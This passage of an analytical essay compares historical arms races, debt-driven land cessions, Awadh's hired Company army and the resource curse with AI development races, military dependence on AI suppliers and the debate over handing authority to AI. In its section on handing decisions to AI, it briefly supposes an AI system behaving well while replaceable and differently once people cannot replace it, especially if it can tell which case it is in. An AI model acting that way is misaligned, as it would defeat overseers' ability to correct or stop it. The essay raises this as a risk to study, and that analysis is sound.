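- In the same year, 10 percent more gunpowder went with about 1.3 percent more captives, after allowing for total cargo.
- When gunpowder was 10 percent above its long-run level, slave exports rose by about 1.5 percent the next year. This estimate gives more weight to years when Britain dominated its main ports. Without the weighting, the effect is 1.2 percent and could easily be chance.
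- A 10 percent rise in slave exports led to about 9 percent more gunpowder the next year, and to further increases for another year or two.

Whatley writes that a 1 percent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 percent over five years. The 50 percent figure appears to be a slip, since the estimates he plots come to about half of 1 percent. That is still a large effect, because gunpowder shipments grew many times over during the century.

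Whatley also looked for changes in gunpowder shipments that had nothing to do with Africa. When Britain's wars ended, its government bought less powder, and manufacturers had spare capacity to supply the African trade cheaply. A 10 percent rise in shipments, predicted from this spare capacity, led to about 1.9 percent more captives the following year. But peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, which could have increased the trade without any extra powder. His adjustment for total cargo removes only part of this problem.

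His placebo tests are less reassuring than he suggests. He replaced gunpowder with each of 17 other imports to see whether harmless goods also seemed to increase slave exports a year later. Wrought iron did, which fits the hypothesis because that category may have included guns. But so did glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one group of textiles, and the estimate for glass is more precise than the one for gunpowder. Chance alone would produce about one such result among the harmless goods, not three. Imports in general may have stimulated slave exports, perhaps because merchants who received more goods could finance more expeditions.

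Whatley's results also depend on how he models the trade. An earlier draft based on the same records, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014), found a cycle only in the first half of the century. It attributed later shipments partly to British merchants dumping gunpowder that the army and navy no longer needed.

Many historians doubt that guns drove enslavement. John Thornton thinks African rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies, for reasons within their own societies. Philip Curtin rejected the "arms for slaves" account of Senegambia even though he had documented a sharp rise in its gun imports. David Northrup argued that around the Bight of Biafra, in present-day Nigeria, most guns went to ordinary people for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Later research on the Aro, a trading network in the region that used force to expand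 inland in the mid-eighteenth century, weakens Northrup's case.

Whatley's results make it hard to argue that guns followed the slave trade without affecting it. They are much weaker evidence for the trap in the table, because annual totals cannot show whether people bought powder out of fear or ambition.

### The Musket Wars

The motives are clearer in New Zealand, where Māori tribes fought a series of wars with imported muskets, mostly between 1818 and 1840. Keane estimates in *Musket wars* that about 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, though nobody knows the actual number. NZHistory, a New Zealand government site, puts the population at perhaps 100,000, so the wars may have killed the equivalent of one in five people.

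Muskets did not bring immediate success. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāti Whātua, with only traditional weapons, ambushed and defeated the musket-carrying Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe. But Ngāpuhi controlled the Bay of Islands, the harbour European ships visited most, and *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) describes their early position in the gun trade as a near-monopoly. European visitors counted about 500 muskets there in 1820. The following year the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika returned from England with 300 muskets. He had got them in Sydney in exchange for most of the presents George IV had given him, and they set off an arms race, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*. His raids gave tribes farther south an urgent reason to buy guns too.

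The prices below come from Keane and from Bentley's *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (1997). British manufacturers valued the cheapest of these guns at five to ten shillings.

| Date and place | Price of one musket |
|---|---|
| 1813, North Cape | 8 pigs and 120 baskets of potatoes |
| 1820, New Zealand | Up to 15 pigs, or 200 baskets of potatoes |
| 1827, Bay of Islands | 10 large pigs, or 120 baskets of potatoes |
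| Early 1830s, Hokianga | Half a ton of dressed flax, plus a quarter of a ton for ammunition |

Tribes reorganised their work to pay these prices. By custom, only men could grow kūmara, or sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow the potatoes that Europeans had introduced. This left men more time to fight. Ngāpuhi war parties took captives and put them to work growing food to exchange for more muskets, which made it easier to take more captives. West African raiders sold the captives themselves for guns, but in both places the captives helped to buy weapons for further fighting.

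In the 1820s tribes also began preparing flax for export to Australia, and trading stations opened along much of the coast. Ngāti Toa, after losing their home at Kāwhia, moved south to the Kāpiti coast partly because they could trade with Europeans there. Tribes often worked so much to pay for muskets that they could not grow enough food, according to Te Ara's *Early trade with Pākehā* (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). In 1831 firearms and related goods made up 68 percent of the value of Sydney's exports to Māori.

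Tribes that bought muskets also needed a steady supply of powder and lead and someone to do repairs, according to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. Yet sellers gained little political power from this need, because there were many of them and Māori buyers learned to bargain. By 1824 Ngāpuhi were turning down unfamiliar French muskets and any with scratches. Competition among sellers gave buyers better guns for their flax, but no single trader could have stopped the arms race by refusing to sell.

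According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, the historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars would have happened without muskets or Europeans. Tribes already went to war as a last resort to settle disputes, and Hongi Hika wanted revenge for two brothers who had died in the earlier defeat. This is a strong objection to the claim that muskets caused the wars, but it explains less well why tribes went short of food to buy muskets. That makes most sense if they feared neighbours who already had them.

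Fighting subsided after muskets became widespread. According to Bentley, Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa had about one musket per warrior by 1830, and several other large tribes were fully armed by 1832. Tribes also redesigned their forts with trenches and screens that slowed attackers under fire. The trader Joel Polack observed in the 1830s that people had less to fear from one another because "physical force is on an equal level". Once a tribe had enough guns, it could stop buying them in large numbers and return to normal production.

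Equal force was only part of the reason the wars ended. NZHistory's *End of the wars* also mentions exhaustion, economies that could no longer support the fighting, and Christian missionaries who helped rivals make peace without losing face. The balance of force also did not protect people outside it. In 1835 two mainland tribes invaded the Chatham Islands and conquered the Moriori, whose customary law forbade killing.

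The wars set off some forty tribal migrations and emptied large areas, which made later European settlement easier. British unease about the gun traders also contributed to the decision to colonise New Zealand in 1840. The arms race thus helped end Māori independence, though no seller had used the trade to demand that Māori give it up.

### Adopting and building AI because rivals do

Many companies feel a similar pressure to adopt new technology. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives for *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), and 64 percent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

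Such pressure is a trap only if one side's gain comes mostly at the other's expense. If muskets had also added 5 to each group's harvest, both groups would have ended with 12, and buying would have been a good decision. AI that helps a company make medicines more cheaply has this kind of benefit, but AI that only helps it win customers from a competitor is more like a musket, because the competitor then buys the same system to win them back. Most companies can also still refuse AI, since few workers yet depend heavily on it.

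Computer security is a closer parallel to the musket trade, because attackers' use of AI pressures defenders to use it too. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Ordinary precautions may therefore protect some organisations from these attacks, as trenches protected Māori forts from gunfire.

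The pressure is strongest among those who build the most advanced AI. The US government called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the reasoning in the table's right-hand column, where a group loses most by holding back because its rival has not.

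A lead in AI can also help a developer extend that lead, as captives' labour helped Ngāpuhi pay for more muskets. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have accelerated other developers.

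### Attempts to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities, which briefly interrupts the use of AI to speed up AI development.

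The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week training pause by Anthropic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The pause may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its own model safer, but the estimate suggests that one developer can do little to slow the whole field.

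Developers could achieve more by slowing down together, but competition law makes this risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

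The subscribers' complaint is partly justified. Rivalry between suppliers has brought AI users lower prices and better alternatives, and companies that agreed to hold back their products could use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel. An agreement limited to security standards or to the largest training runs would preserve more of that competition than a general promise to slow down.

### What would count as a truce

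Māori tribes sometimes agreed not to use muskets. In 1819 northern and southern Ngāpuhi fought each other with traditional weapons, although they had guns, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Each side could see at once whether the other was keeping to the agreement, and they would have to live near each other afterwards. Rival AI companies and governments have weaker ties and can't see much of what the others do.

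The wider peace of the 1830s did not require such trust, because it came after most tribes had armed. A tribe could have enough muskets, since a warrior could use only one at a time and the guns of 1832 were not much better than those of 1820. AI may not allow a similar peace, because a developer that matches its rival's model today may be behind again within months. Unless AI progress slows or defence becomes much easier than attack, the two sides may never reach a point where both can stop acquiring better models.

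To refuse together, developers or governments would have to agree not to build AI systems beyond a certain level, and be able to check that others were complying. In one respect this is easier than it would have been with muskets, which arrived on many different ships, because the most advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers and large data centres are hard to hide. But better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same chips, and inspectors might not notice them.

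To work, a refusal also has to include the strongest rivals. The Catholic ban on gun sales failed because it did not bind Protestant traders. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

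Rivalry could also determine how much control people give to AI systems that act on their own. An army or trading firm whose staff check every decision may lose to one that lets its system act immediately. Both might then stop checking, even if both would rather everyone checked. The system would not have to deceive or threaten anyone to gain this authority.

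## Debt, hired armies and the transfer of government to outsiders

A ruler who feared well-armed neighbours could hire a modern army from a foreign power instead of building one. If he was short of money, he could borrow it abroad. Both arrangements began as commercial agreements and sometimes ended with foreigners running the country.

### How a debt comes due in land

Debt can grow out of trade in four steps:

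1. *Credit.* A trader hands over goods now in return for future output, such as next season's skins or cotton.
2. *Shortfall.* The price of that output falls, or the harvest fails, and the borrower cannot pay in full.
3. *Renewal.* The trader adds the unpaid part to the debt, with interest, and keeps supplying goods.
4. *Settlement.* The debt outgrows the borrower's income, so the creditor asks for land or for the right to collect taxes.

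Suppose a community buys imported goods worth 50 a year and pays for them with skins. If the price of skins drops by a fifth, the community earns 40 and borrows the other 10 at 10 percent interest. After ten such years it owes 159, about four years' earnings. If it refused to pay, it would lose next year's goods, because its creditor is also its supplier.

President Thomas Jefferson hoped to use trade debt to acquire Native American land. On 27 February 1803, he wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that the government would expand its trading houses. It would be glad to see "the good & influential individuals" among Native Americans "run in debt", he wrote, because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to give up land.

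Jefferson told Harrison that this letter was private and that his official instructions covered only parts of the policy. The trading houses would sell at cost. Private traders could not afford this, so they would leave the business without the government offending anyone. American settlements would gradually surround the Native nations, whose people would either become citizens or move west of the Mississippi. As for resistance, he presumed the nations could see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them".

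### The Choctaw treaty of 1805

Two years later the Choctaw, who could no longer play Spain off against the United States, sold land to settle a debt. The creditor was Panton, Leslie and Company, a British firm that traded from Spanish Florida and claimed $46,000. According to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the US government would not let the firm take land directly, but it was willing to buy the land itself and let the money go to the firm.

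Jefferson wanted land along the Mississippi, where settlers could form a militia against France or Spain. The Choctaw chiefs refused to sell it and offered a large area farther south. James Robertson and Silas Dinsmoor accepted for the United States and signed a treaty of limits with the Choctaw on 16 November 1805.

| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| Merchants the Choctaw owed, and people whose livestock or property Choctaws had damaged | $48,000 |
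| John Pitchlynn, the US interpreter | $2,500 |
| The Choctaw nation | $3,000 a year in goods |
| Three principal chiefs | $500 each, plus $150 a year while in office |

The treaty did not separate the merchants' money from the damage claims. If the firm got everything it claimed, it took 91 percent of the $50,500 that the United States paid up front for the land. American Local History Network's figures add up to almost six million acres, so the up-front price was about 0.8 cents an acre. Including the yearly goods, valued at another $50,000 using a 6 percent interest rate, roughly doubles that price. The government was then selling public land to settlers for at least $2 an acre, though it had to survey the land and find buyers first.

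Whether Jefferson's plan caused any of this is disputed. Access Genealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense* argues that historians have made too much of his letter. The government told the men who ran its trading houses to limit credit, and the house that served the Choctaw allowed few debts. Ben James, a white trader who lived among the Choctaw, and his family had run up most of what the Choctaw owed Panton, Leslie. Access Genealogy also shows that several Choctaw leaders owed money to the government's trading house in 1816, but American officials did not use these debts as leverage in that year's treaty. Jefferson set the 1805 treaty aside because it covered the wrong land, and sent it to the Senate only in 1808, when relations with Spain had worsened.

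This is good evidence that the United States did not lure the Choctaw into debt, but weaker evidence that the policy had no effect. By Access Genealogy's own account, the firm began pressing for a settlement when it realised that it could not compete with the United States for Choctaw skins. Jefferson had expected the trading houses to push private traders out, and in this case they also gave the departing firm a reason to collect its debts.

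The Chickasaw had a similar experience that year. Two of their leaders told American officials that they had no land to sell. The US agent then brought up more than $20,000 that members of the tribe owed trading companies, and the Chickasaw gave up 2.25 million acres to have the debts paid, according to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government in order to pay $20,000*.

Both nations held their land in common, so all their members paid for debts that individuals had run up. A trader who lent to one family could therefore hope to collect from the whole nation.

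Native traders used this system to their own advantage. Nichols (2016), in *Indian Factories and the American Empire of Commerce*, agrees that Jefferson's party wanted trade and debt to make Native people more willing to sell land. But many of them had several trading partners, and they used the government's posts to sell goods that nobody else wanted. European demand for deer leather was falling, yet one post in Louisiana bought 130,000 pounds of deerskins between 1806 and 1811. Nichols (2017), in *Dispossession and Integration*, adds that Chickasaw leaders bargained shrewdly when they sold land. But they were negotiating the price with a buyer who could also threaten to remove them by force.

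### How Egypt lost control of its budget

Egypt's rulers, who took the title of khedive in 1867, governed the country with little interference from the Ottoman sultan, their nominal superior. Their first foreign loan, in 1862, was for about £3.3 million. Ismail came to power the next year, during the American Civil War, when Egyptian cotton sold at extraordinary prices. He borrowed heavily against the income from cotton and kept borrowing after the war ended and the price fell.

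British administrators later blamed Egypt's debt on Ismail's extravagance. *Khedive Ismail, 1863-79*, from the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, also reports a more balanced view held at the time, that Ismail had inherited debts and a bad agreement over the Suez Canal from his uncle, and had spent much of the money on building and repairs. European lenders and contractors also took a large share. Lutsky's Marxist history, *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969), puts the foreign debt at £94 million by 1876. Some £26 million of Egypt's debt was short-term, at interest of up to 25 percent. Lutsky also calculates that Egypt paid 325 million francs for railways that had cost 75 million to build.

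Lenders also handed over much less than the face value of their loans. In 1873 Ismail borrowed £32 million at 7 percent but received only about £20 million, so he was paying about 11 percent on the money he received.

In 1875 Ismail sold Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for £4 million, but a few months later he stopped paying interest on the country's debt. Representatives of the British and French creditors then negotiated an arrangement that sent the taxes of the most productive provinces directly to a foreign debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette Publique. Two European controllers supervised the rest of Egypt's finances. By 1877, according to Country Studies, more than 60 percent of the government's revenue went to its creditors.

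Egypt kept up its debt payments, but its creditors wanted more control. In 1878 a commission of inquiry gained the right to question any official and demand any record. It recommended limits on Ismail's power, and he accepted a cabinet that included two Europeans. He also gave up his family estates, about a fifth of Egypt's farmland according to The Rothschild Archive, as security for another loan.

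The new cabinet put 2,500 army officers on half pay. Officers occupied the finance ministry, and an assembly of notables demanded that ministers answer to it. In 1879 Ismail used this opposition to dismiss the Europeans. Britain and France persuaded the sultan to depose him in favour of his son Tawfiq, and an 1880 law limited the Egyptian government to half of its revenue.

By early 1882 Colonel Ahmad Urabi, who led a movement against European control, was minister of war. A British and French note of support for Tawfiq only made Urabi more popular. After riots in Alexandria, the British fleet bombarded the city in July, and an army of 20,000 defeated Urabi in September. The last British troops left in 1956.

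### Bondholders or the canal

Historians still argue about why Britain invaded Egypt. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher describe a government that reluctantly stepped in when order in Egypt broke down, to protect the Suez Canal, its route to India. Hopkins rejects this in *The Victorians and Africa*, arguing that the causes lay in Britain, where both main parties wanted to protect large and growing economic interests in Egypt. H. C. G. Matthew, the biographer of Prime Minister William Gladstone, discovered that Gladstone had more than a third of his investments in Egyptian bonds, though this doesn't prove that they influenced him.

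Yıldızeli, in *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*, sees less need to choose between these explanations. The canal, the bondholders and British prestige each mattered to some people, and together these concerns united the two parties.

Debt alone does not explain why Egypt was colonised. From 1881, representatives of foreign bondholders collected more than a quarter of the Ottoman Empire's revenue, but the empire remained independent. Tunçer (2015), in *Political Control and Military Conquest*, treats Egypt as an exception because, among the countries whose creditors gained such powers, it was the only one where financial control led to colonisation. The canal is the obvious difference. But the debt matters even if the British cabinet cared only about the canal. The disorder that alarmed the cabinet was largely a revolt against foreign control of the budget, and Egypt would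 not have been under that control without the debt.

### Awadh and the hired army

The East India Company, a British trading company that came to rule much of India, hired out its army to Indian rulers. Under an arrangement later called a subsidiary alliance, a ruler paid for Company troops stationed in his territory and let the Company control his foreign relations. Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain, kept this arrangement for longer than almost any other state.

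The Company defeated Awadh's ruler, the nawab Shuja-ud-Daula, in 1764. It returned most of his land and promised to help defend it at his expense. A later agreement limited his own army to 35,000 men. He benefited from the alliance at first, using a Company brigade to conquer a neighbouring territory in 1774. The price of the alliance then rose under almost every new agreement.

| Year | What the nawab agreed to give for Company troops |
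|---|---|
| 1773 | 210,000 rupees a month for a brigade when he used it (2.5 million for a full year) |
| 1775 | 260,000 rupees a month (3.1 million a year) |
| 1787 | 5 million rupees a year |
| 1798 | 7.6 million rupees a year |
| 1801 | Land that yielded 13.5 million rupees a year |

Shuja's son, Asaf-ud-Daula, fell far behind with these payments. In 1781 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, pressed him to seize treasure from his mother and grandmother to pay the arrears. After Asaf-ud-Daula died, the Company deposed his successor and installed Saadat Ali Khan, who accepted the 1798 terms, which allowed the Company to station more troops in Awadh if necessary and charge him for them.

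In 1799 a new governor-general, Richard Wellesley, decided that more troops were necessary. He also told the nawab, Saadat Ali, to disband most of his own army, which Wellesley considered useless and disloyal. Company regiments started to arrive before Saadat Ali had agreed. He had been paying on time, but when he warned that he might be unable to pay for the new troops, Wellesley demanded land as security. Saadat Ali lost roughly half his territory as a result.

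By then the nawab could not realistically refuse. The best soldiers in Awadh took orders from the Company, and he had to send most of his own away. Each payment had also made the Company stronger. Once it held the land, it could pay for the troops without him, so it no longer needed his consent.

The 1801 treaty capped the nawab's remaining forces and obliged him to govern well and follow the Company's advice. It also ended the annual payments, and Awadh soon had money to spare. In the 1810s and 1820s its rulers lent the Company tens of millions of rupees, but the loans did not protect them from the Company, which had an army in their country. In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, citing misgovernment. Its king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign away his powers, but he saw no point in fighting and had his guns dismounted and his soldiers disarmed. The next year Awadh became a centre of the great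 rebellion against the Company.

Thomas Munro, a senior Company official, had warned in 1817 that subsidiary alliances made governments weak and oppressive. A ruler with foreign troops to protect him had less to fear from his subjects, and so less reason to treat them well. If Munro was right, the alliance helped cause the misgovernment that the Company later gave as its reason for annexation.

However, most rulers who signed such alliances kept their thrones. Hyderabad disbanded its French-trained regiments under an alliance of 1798 and later lost a province over unpaid military costs, but it still had its own ruler when the British left in 1947. Hiring the Company's army usually made a state a client, but only sometimes led to annexation.

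### Direct and indirect rule

The economist Lakshmi Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, asks whether people were better off where annexation went ahead. The British tended to annex the better farmland, so the higher farm productivity later found in areas they governed directly is not by itself evidence that their rule helped.

To get around this, Iyer used a policy in force from 1848 to 1856, under which the British refused to recognise adopted heirs and took over states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Such deaths were largely due to luck and had little to do with the quality of the land. In this comparison, directly ruled areas had no advantage in farming, and after independence they had fewer schools, health centres and roads than areas that had kept their Indian rulers.

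The British took only a handful of states under this policy, so the estimate depends on a few places. Awadh was not one of them, since its king had heirs. Iyer's results don't contradict Munro, because Iyer compares client states with British provinces, while Munro compared them with independent states. But the results are evidence against the argument that replacing local rulers with a more advanced outsider would improve government.

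### Debt to AI suppliers

Debt carries over poorly, since people buy or rent AI and do not borrow from it. An AI system that could own property might lend one day, but nothing like that yet exists on a scale that matters. A few weaker counterparts do:

- *Low introductory prices.* In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Jefferson's trading houses also sold cheaply to gain customers and displace rivals. But an agency that stops using a model owes nothing, whereas a hunter who stopped trading still had his debts.
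- *Borrowing to build.* A country may take foreign loans for data centres and expect to repay them from the income they bring in. If that income falls short, its creditors could ask for cheap electricity, tax concessions or control of the site. This would be ordinary debt, with the same dangers as Ismail's railways.
- *Work put off until later.* A firm can let AI write software that none of its staff understand. It saves time now and needs AI to maintain the software later. Programmers call this technical debt, but there is no creditor who can demand land for it. It is closer to a loss of skill.

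The closest AI parallel to the Choctaw case would be an obligation that some people take on and others have to meet. For example, if a ministry signed a twenty-year contract for AI services, later governments would have to honour it or pay to end it.

### Armies that rely on AI suppliers

Hired armies have a closer counterpart in the US military's purchases of AI and software from private companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That summer the US Army also agreed to buy up to $10 billion of software and data services from Palantir over ten years. In December the department began offering Google's Gemini to its roughly three million staff through an internal website.

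AI suppliers have already disagreed with armed forces over how the forces may use their products. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit lost little because it had somewhere else to put its data, which the Guardian reported it had moved within days of the first story.

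The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

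Trump gave the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. That roughly measures the department's dependence, because it is how long the government thought it needed to replace one supplier. Saadat Ali could not have replaced the Company's regiments however long he had. Unlike him, the US government also had its own army, and Anthropic could refuse to sell to it but could not use force against it.

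Other countries are more exposed. A government that runs its air defence on American AI models depends on a supplier that answers to a foreign state with its own armed forces, much as Awadh's supplier was a military power. That government would be in the nawab's position if it had also let go of the officers and analysts who used to do the work. Keeping enough of them to operate without the system for six months would be expensive and would look wasteful in most years.

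A supplier's ability to refuse a government can protect citizens. One of Anthropic's exceptions concerned surveillance of the American public, which took no part in the negotiation. A government that did not depend on its suppliers could ignore such objections.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI systems more capable than themselves. In an Axios report on 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems.

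People who favor letting AI make decisions often compare it with self-driving cars. They say that once the figures show a machine is safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They likewise argue that if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to his past support for human control and said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

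Rival executives had already taken the other side, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

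On the day the Axios article appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). According to Mills, he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should often have more freedom in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies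 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, since nobody quoted in the dispute argued that AI should govern now, and all their companies sell systems that make decisions. Amodei's distinction between governing and carrying out a task makes sense for cars and medicines, because people who stop driving can still vote and change the rules for cars.

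Defence is a harder case. In 1773 the nawabs of Awadh handed over only the task of defence, to people who did it better, and after 1801 they could not take it back. Amodei's distinction is least secure for tasks like this, including autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies might need. The same applies to any system that collects taxes, runs the police or guards the computers that other AI systems run on, because whoever controls these can resist an order to stop.

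A good safety record would not be enough to justify relying on AI for such tasks. The Company's brigade served Shuja well in 1774, when he still had an army of his own, but that was poor evidence of what the Company would do once his successors had no alternative to its troops. An AI system's record while people can still replace it is similarly poor evidence of how it would behave once they cannot, particularly if the system can tell whether they still can.

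## Governments that lived on resource income

Once the East India Company had land to pay for its troops, it could ignore Saadat Ali. A government that earns enough from selling oil or minerals abroad can similarly ignore its own citizens, because it can pay officials and soldiers with money that few citizens helped to produce.

The resource curse is the disputed claim that resource wealth tends to harm growth, democracy or public investment. The "intelligence curse", a similar prediction about income from AI, is named after it. Researchers have tested the resource curse in hundreds of studies, so the evidence on it is better than the evidence on most of the ways societies have lost bargaining power.

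### Why a government might stop listening

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing mainly about Iran, used the term "rentier states" for countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, rather than from working or taking business risks.

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) adds that only a few people produce the rent and that the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states fitted this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of workers.

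A government that lives on resource income can get by with almost no taxes, and Beblawi argues that people who pay no tax demand much less of a say in politics. The government can also buy support. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began to buy land from prominent families at prices that had little relation to its market value. When a ruler spends money this way, people compete for his favours instead of asking how he spends it.

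Beblawi describes these governments' public services as usually adequate, sometimes excellent, and free or nearly free. The bargaining rule from the opening example helps to explain how citizens can be comfortable and still have little power. In that example, the total was 100, citizens had a fallback of 40 and the government one of 20, and citizens got 60. If the government also has oil worth 60, which it can sell without its citizens' cooperation, the total rises to 160 and the government's fallback to 80. That still leaves 40 to split, so citizens again get 40 + 20 = 60, and the government keeps the full value of the oil.

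In this example, oil therefore harms citizens only if a government with plenty of money cares less about collecting their taxes. If their cooperation now adds 20 instead of 40, they get 40 + 10 = 50. The ruler may make up the difference with oil money, but citizens have little power to insist on it.

The Gulf's ruling families were in power before the oil money arrived, so their survival is weak evidence for the theory. Testing it requires comparing the Gulf states with similar places that had no oil income.

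### Lost industries and armed conflict

Resource income can also do harm unrelated to taxes, such as Dutch disease, in which a resource boom makes a country's other exports unprofitable. *The Economist* coined the term in 1977 for the Netherlands, where manufacturing had declined after the discovery of natural gas.

Suppose a workshop sells tables abroad for $100 each. At 10 crowns to the dollar, it receives 1,000 crowns per table, and its costs are 900. The country then starts exporting oil. The oil exporters exchange their dollars for crowns, which pushes up the value of the crown until a dollar buys only 8. Each table now brings in 800 crowns, so the workshop loses 100 crowns per table instead of making 100. It would have to charge $112.50 to cover its costs, and more if the oil industry also drove up wages.

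Most people gain at first, because a stronger crown makes imports cheaper. When the oil runs out, the exchange rate may return to 10, but by then the workshop has closed and its workers have lost their skills, much as Indian spinners did. This can happen even under an honest and democratic government.

The other danger is fighting over the revenue. Rebels can steal the resource, extort money from the companies that extract it, or try to secede and keep the income. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, points out that studies link only onshore oil to a higher risk of war. This helps to separate these motives from the theory that oil causes wars by weakening governments, because offshore oil should then cause them too. The risk is greatest where the oil lies in an area inhabited by a marginalised ethnic group. It falls again at very high levels of wealth, perhaps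 because the government can then afford to buy off or repress its opponents.

Later findings differ on how general this is. Hodler, Lechner and Raschky, in *Reassessing the Resource Curse Using Causal Machine Learning*, studied 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa and found that mining increased both economic development and conflict. Duodu (2025), in *Where Do Oil Windfalls Reach?*, compared areas with and without petroleum within the same countries. During the 1998–2008 boom, the petroleum areas became about 8 percent brighter at night, a sign of economic activity, but organised conflict did not rise systematically overall.

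### Does resource wealth slow growth?

Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner began the statistical debate in 1995. They found that countries whose resource exports were large relative to their economies around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades.

Measuring resource dependence as the ratio of resource exports to GDP has a serious weakness. If two countries each export oil worth 10, and one has an economy of 100 and the other of 40, their ratios are 10 percent and 25 percent. The second country looks more dependent on oil because the rest of its economy is small, and whatever kept it small may also slow its later growth. Ross similarly notes that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used it all at home, while Nigerians were too poor to use most of theirs, so they exported it.

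Later studies have not settled whether natural resources slow economic growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reports that about 40 percent of empirical papers find a negative effect, 40 percent find none and 20 percent find a positive one. It combines 605 estimates from 43 studies and finds only weak support for a resource curse after adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results. *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017), which covers 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, finds a mild curse only in developing countries, and the curse disappears where institutions are at their best.

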